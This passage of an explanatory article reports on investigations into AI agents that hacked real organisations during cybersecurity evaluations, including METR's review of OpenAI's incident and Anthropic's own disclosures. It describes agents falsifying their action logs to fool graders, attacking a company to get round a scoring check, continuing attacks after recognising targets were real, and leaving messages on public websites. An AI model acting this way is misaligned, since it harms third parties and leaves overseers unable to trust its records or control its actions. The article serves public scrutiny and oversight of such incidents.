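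The investigators also could not question the prototype that led the attack, or rerun its tasks to test an explanation, because OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of cutting off access to it.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except a general description of the terms. The investigators could state whether they thought anything important was missing, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

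METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other AI companies from inviting investigators in, and it admits with unusual frankness that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Readers have to trust that METR worries more about the serious damage a false statement could do to its reputation than about the risk of losing access to the next incident over a true but unwelcome one. The statement of terms at least tells them the conditions METR worked under.

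The scope of METR's review is a more serious limit. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the agents and the data, not to establish why staff had let the tests continue in June. Outsiders therefore examined the agents' conduct closely, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions made by the people in charge.

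### Agents that falsified their own records

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, the agents had falsified the record of their actions. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran instead. Dai and colleagues had to alter aider to make it falsify its log, whereas these agents worked out how to do it themselves and shared the method. The agents were trying to deceive the software that they thought would mark their work, and METR found very little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

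All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. This is only partly reassuring, because a skilful forgery would be harder to find. METR argues that if agents had managed one, it would also have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

OpenAI states in its own report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received, but METR assumed that any grader reading transcripts would have used similar ones. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not raise the point. OpenAI should explain the discrepancy, because its plan for preventing another incident depends heavily on monitoring what agents write and do.

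The investigators could not read all this material themselves because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on it. Using a model involved in the attack to summarise the evidence made the investigation less independent than it would normally be.

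METR says the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI, but its agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR caught these errors but expects that there are others, and it could not rule out that the model had lied. Hugging Face avoided the conflict of interest by using an unrelated model for its own analysis, but this did not prevent ordinary mistakes.

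### Two explanations of the motive

ExploitGym consists of 898 exercises in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. In July OpenAI said the models had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions. METR concluded that most of them seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored, rather than solutions.

The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags. But after reading the published paper about the test, they believed the scoring software would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the approved way, so they attacked another company to get round that check. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they generated.

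METR's evidence for this motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. It had a model label the reasons 100 agents gave as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned the scoring and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The model labelled the scoring as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident, but accepts that beliefs about the scoring led many agents to continue.

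The best evidence about the cause may be a count of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, which does not depend on what they wrote about their motives. Of the 898 exercises in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the exercises discussed. Being stuck evidently had a lot to do with the incident, whatever motive followed.

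### Anthropic's search of its own past

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and covered the transcripts of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In the most serious case, an agent gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The earliest incident dated from April.

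Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account three days later. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, there was no second record to compare for these victims. They might never have found out if Anthropic had said nothing.

The chance of getting caught was therefore low, though Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had its own reasons to investigate. The penalty for keeping quiet was also uncertain, and Anthropic deserves credit for coming forward. It also promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, which would give outsiders at least a little to check.

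Anthropic's count was too low because it had missed a fourth incident, in January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had used AI agents for the search so that it could disclose quickly, and that they missed a set of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, the company found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Preparing for an outside review thus exposed the mistake before METR had seen the evidence. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports.

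Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed more than its description of them. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

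Most of the facts behind this second explanation were in the first account. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and that it carried on each time. A careful reader in July could have disputed the company's conclusion from the company's own evidence, which is a good reason to publish the events separately from the explanation.

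METR's access to Anthropic's records should also be broader than it was at OpenAI. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that this access will include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could show whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

### What strangers found on the web

On 4 September, Reuters reported that AI agents had also used a German website as a message board, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Independent researchers had discovered this activity. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the researchers had asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list kinds of websites where an agent with limited access might still be able to leave text, and then searched such sites. One was DseWiki, a nearly abandoned programming site that anyone could edit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been using it for about two months.

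Others joined in within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an AI researcher in Germany, gave the group's data to his own agent and told it to search for the odd names and phrases the agents had used. He and other volunteers have traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. By 9 September, Reuters had counted at least ten sites beyond the first, including a high-school teacher's chemistry pages.

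The edits were public, so anyone who could read them could check these finds, which was not true of anything the companies published. A familiar phrase on an old website suggests whose agent wrote it, but only the company's records can show which agent it was, what task it had, and whether anybody at the company knew.

OpenAI told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. That is reasonable, but a company that chooses the subject of its report also chooses what to leave out, even if the report is accurate. OpenAI later told ITPro that its wider review was continuing, that it was handling the most harmful cases first, and that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

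Four people familiar with the matter gave Reuters a less flattering explanation, saying that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to widen the investigation but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI's spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". This denial does not fully address the allegation, which was about widening the investigation. But the four sources are anonymous, so nobody outside Reuters can ask them what they saw or hold them to their account.

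### Demands for answers

Calls for a fuller account began within days of OpenAI's first statement. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Such requests put some pressure on OpenAI, but it could answer them as fully or as briefly as it liked.

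State attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records. That was a useful first step, since later investigators can only examine what survives.

Members of Congress also wanted answers, and Representative Pat Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November. At a hearing, members could at least ask follow-up questions. Fortune reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union. He suggested that this might show the need for mandatory rules.

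The European Commission has gone further. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as early as December. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, in which case the Commission might have no power to pursue them.

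If the Act does apply, a company could face a large fine for a misleading sentence in a reply to the Commission, while the same sentence in a blog post would mostly do some damage to its reputation. An investigation could also examine what METR's agreement left out, including why OpenAI's staff let the tests go on after 27 June.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

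The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both versions could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff tell an outside evaluator, especially about security weaknesses or other people's data, and an employee whose job is to work with that evaluator can break those rules. A company can also enforce such rules most strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. To decide between the two versions, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules then in force, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

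Whoever is right, other researchers at OpenAI who want to answer METR's next question have to work out which answers could get them fired, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA knows in advance what protection she will have. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data, and some of what the investigators needed to know was not in any transcript.
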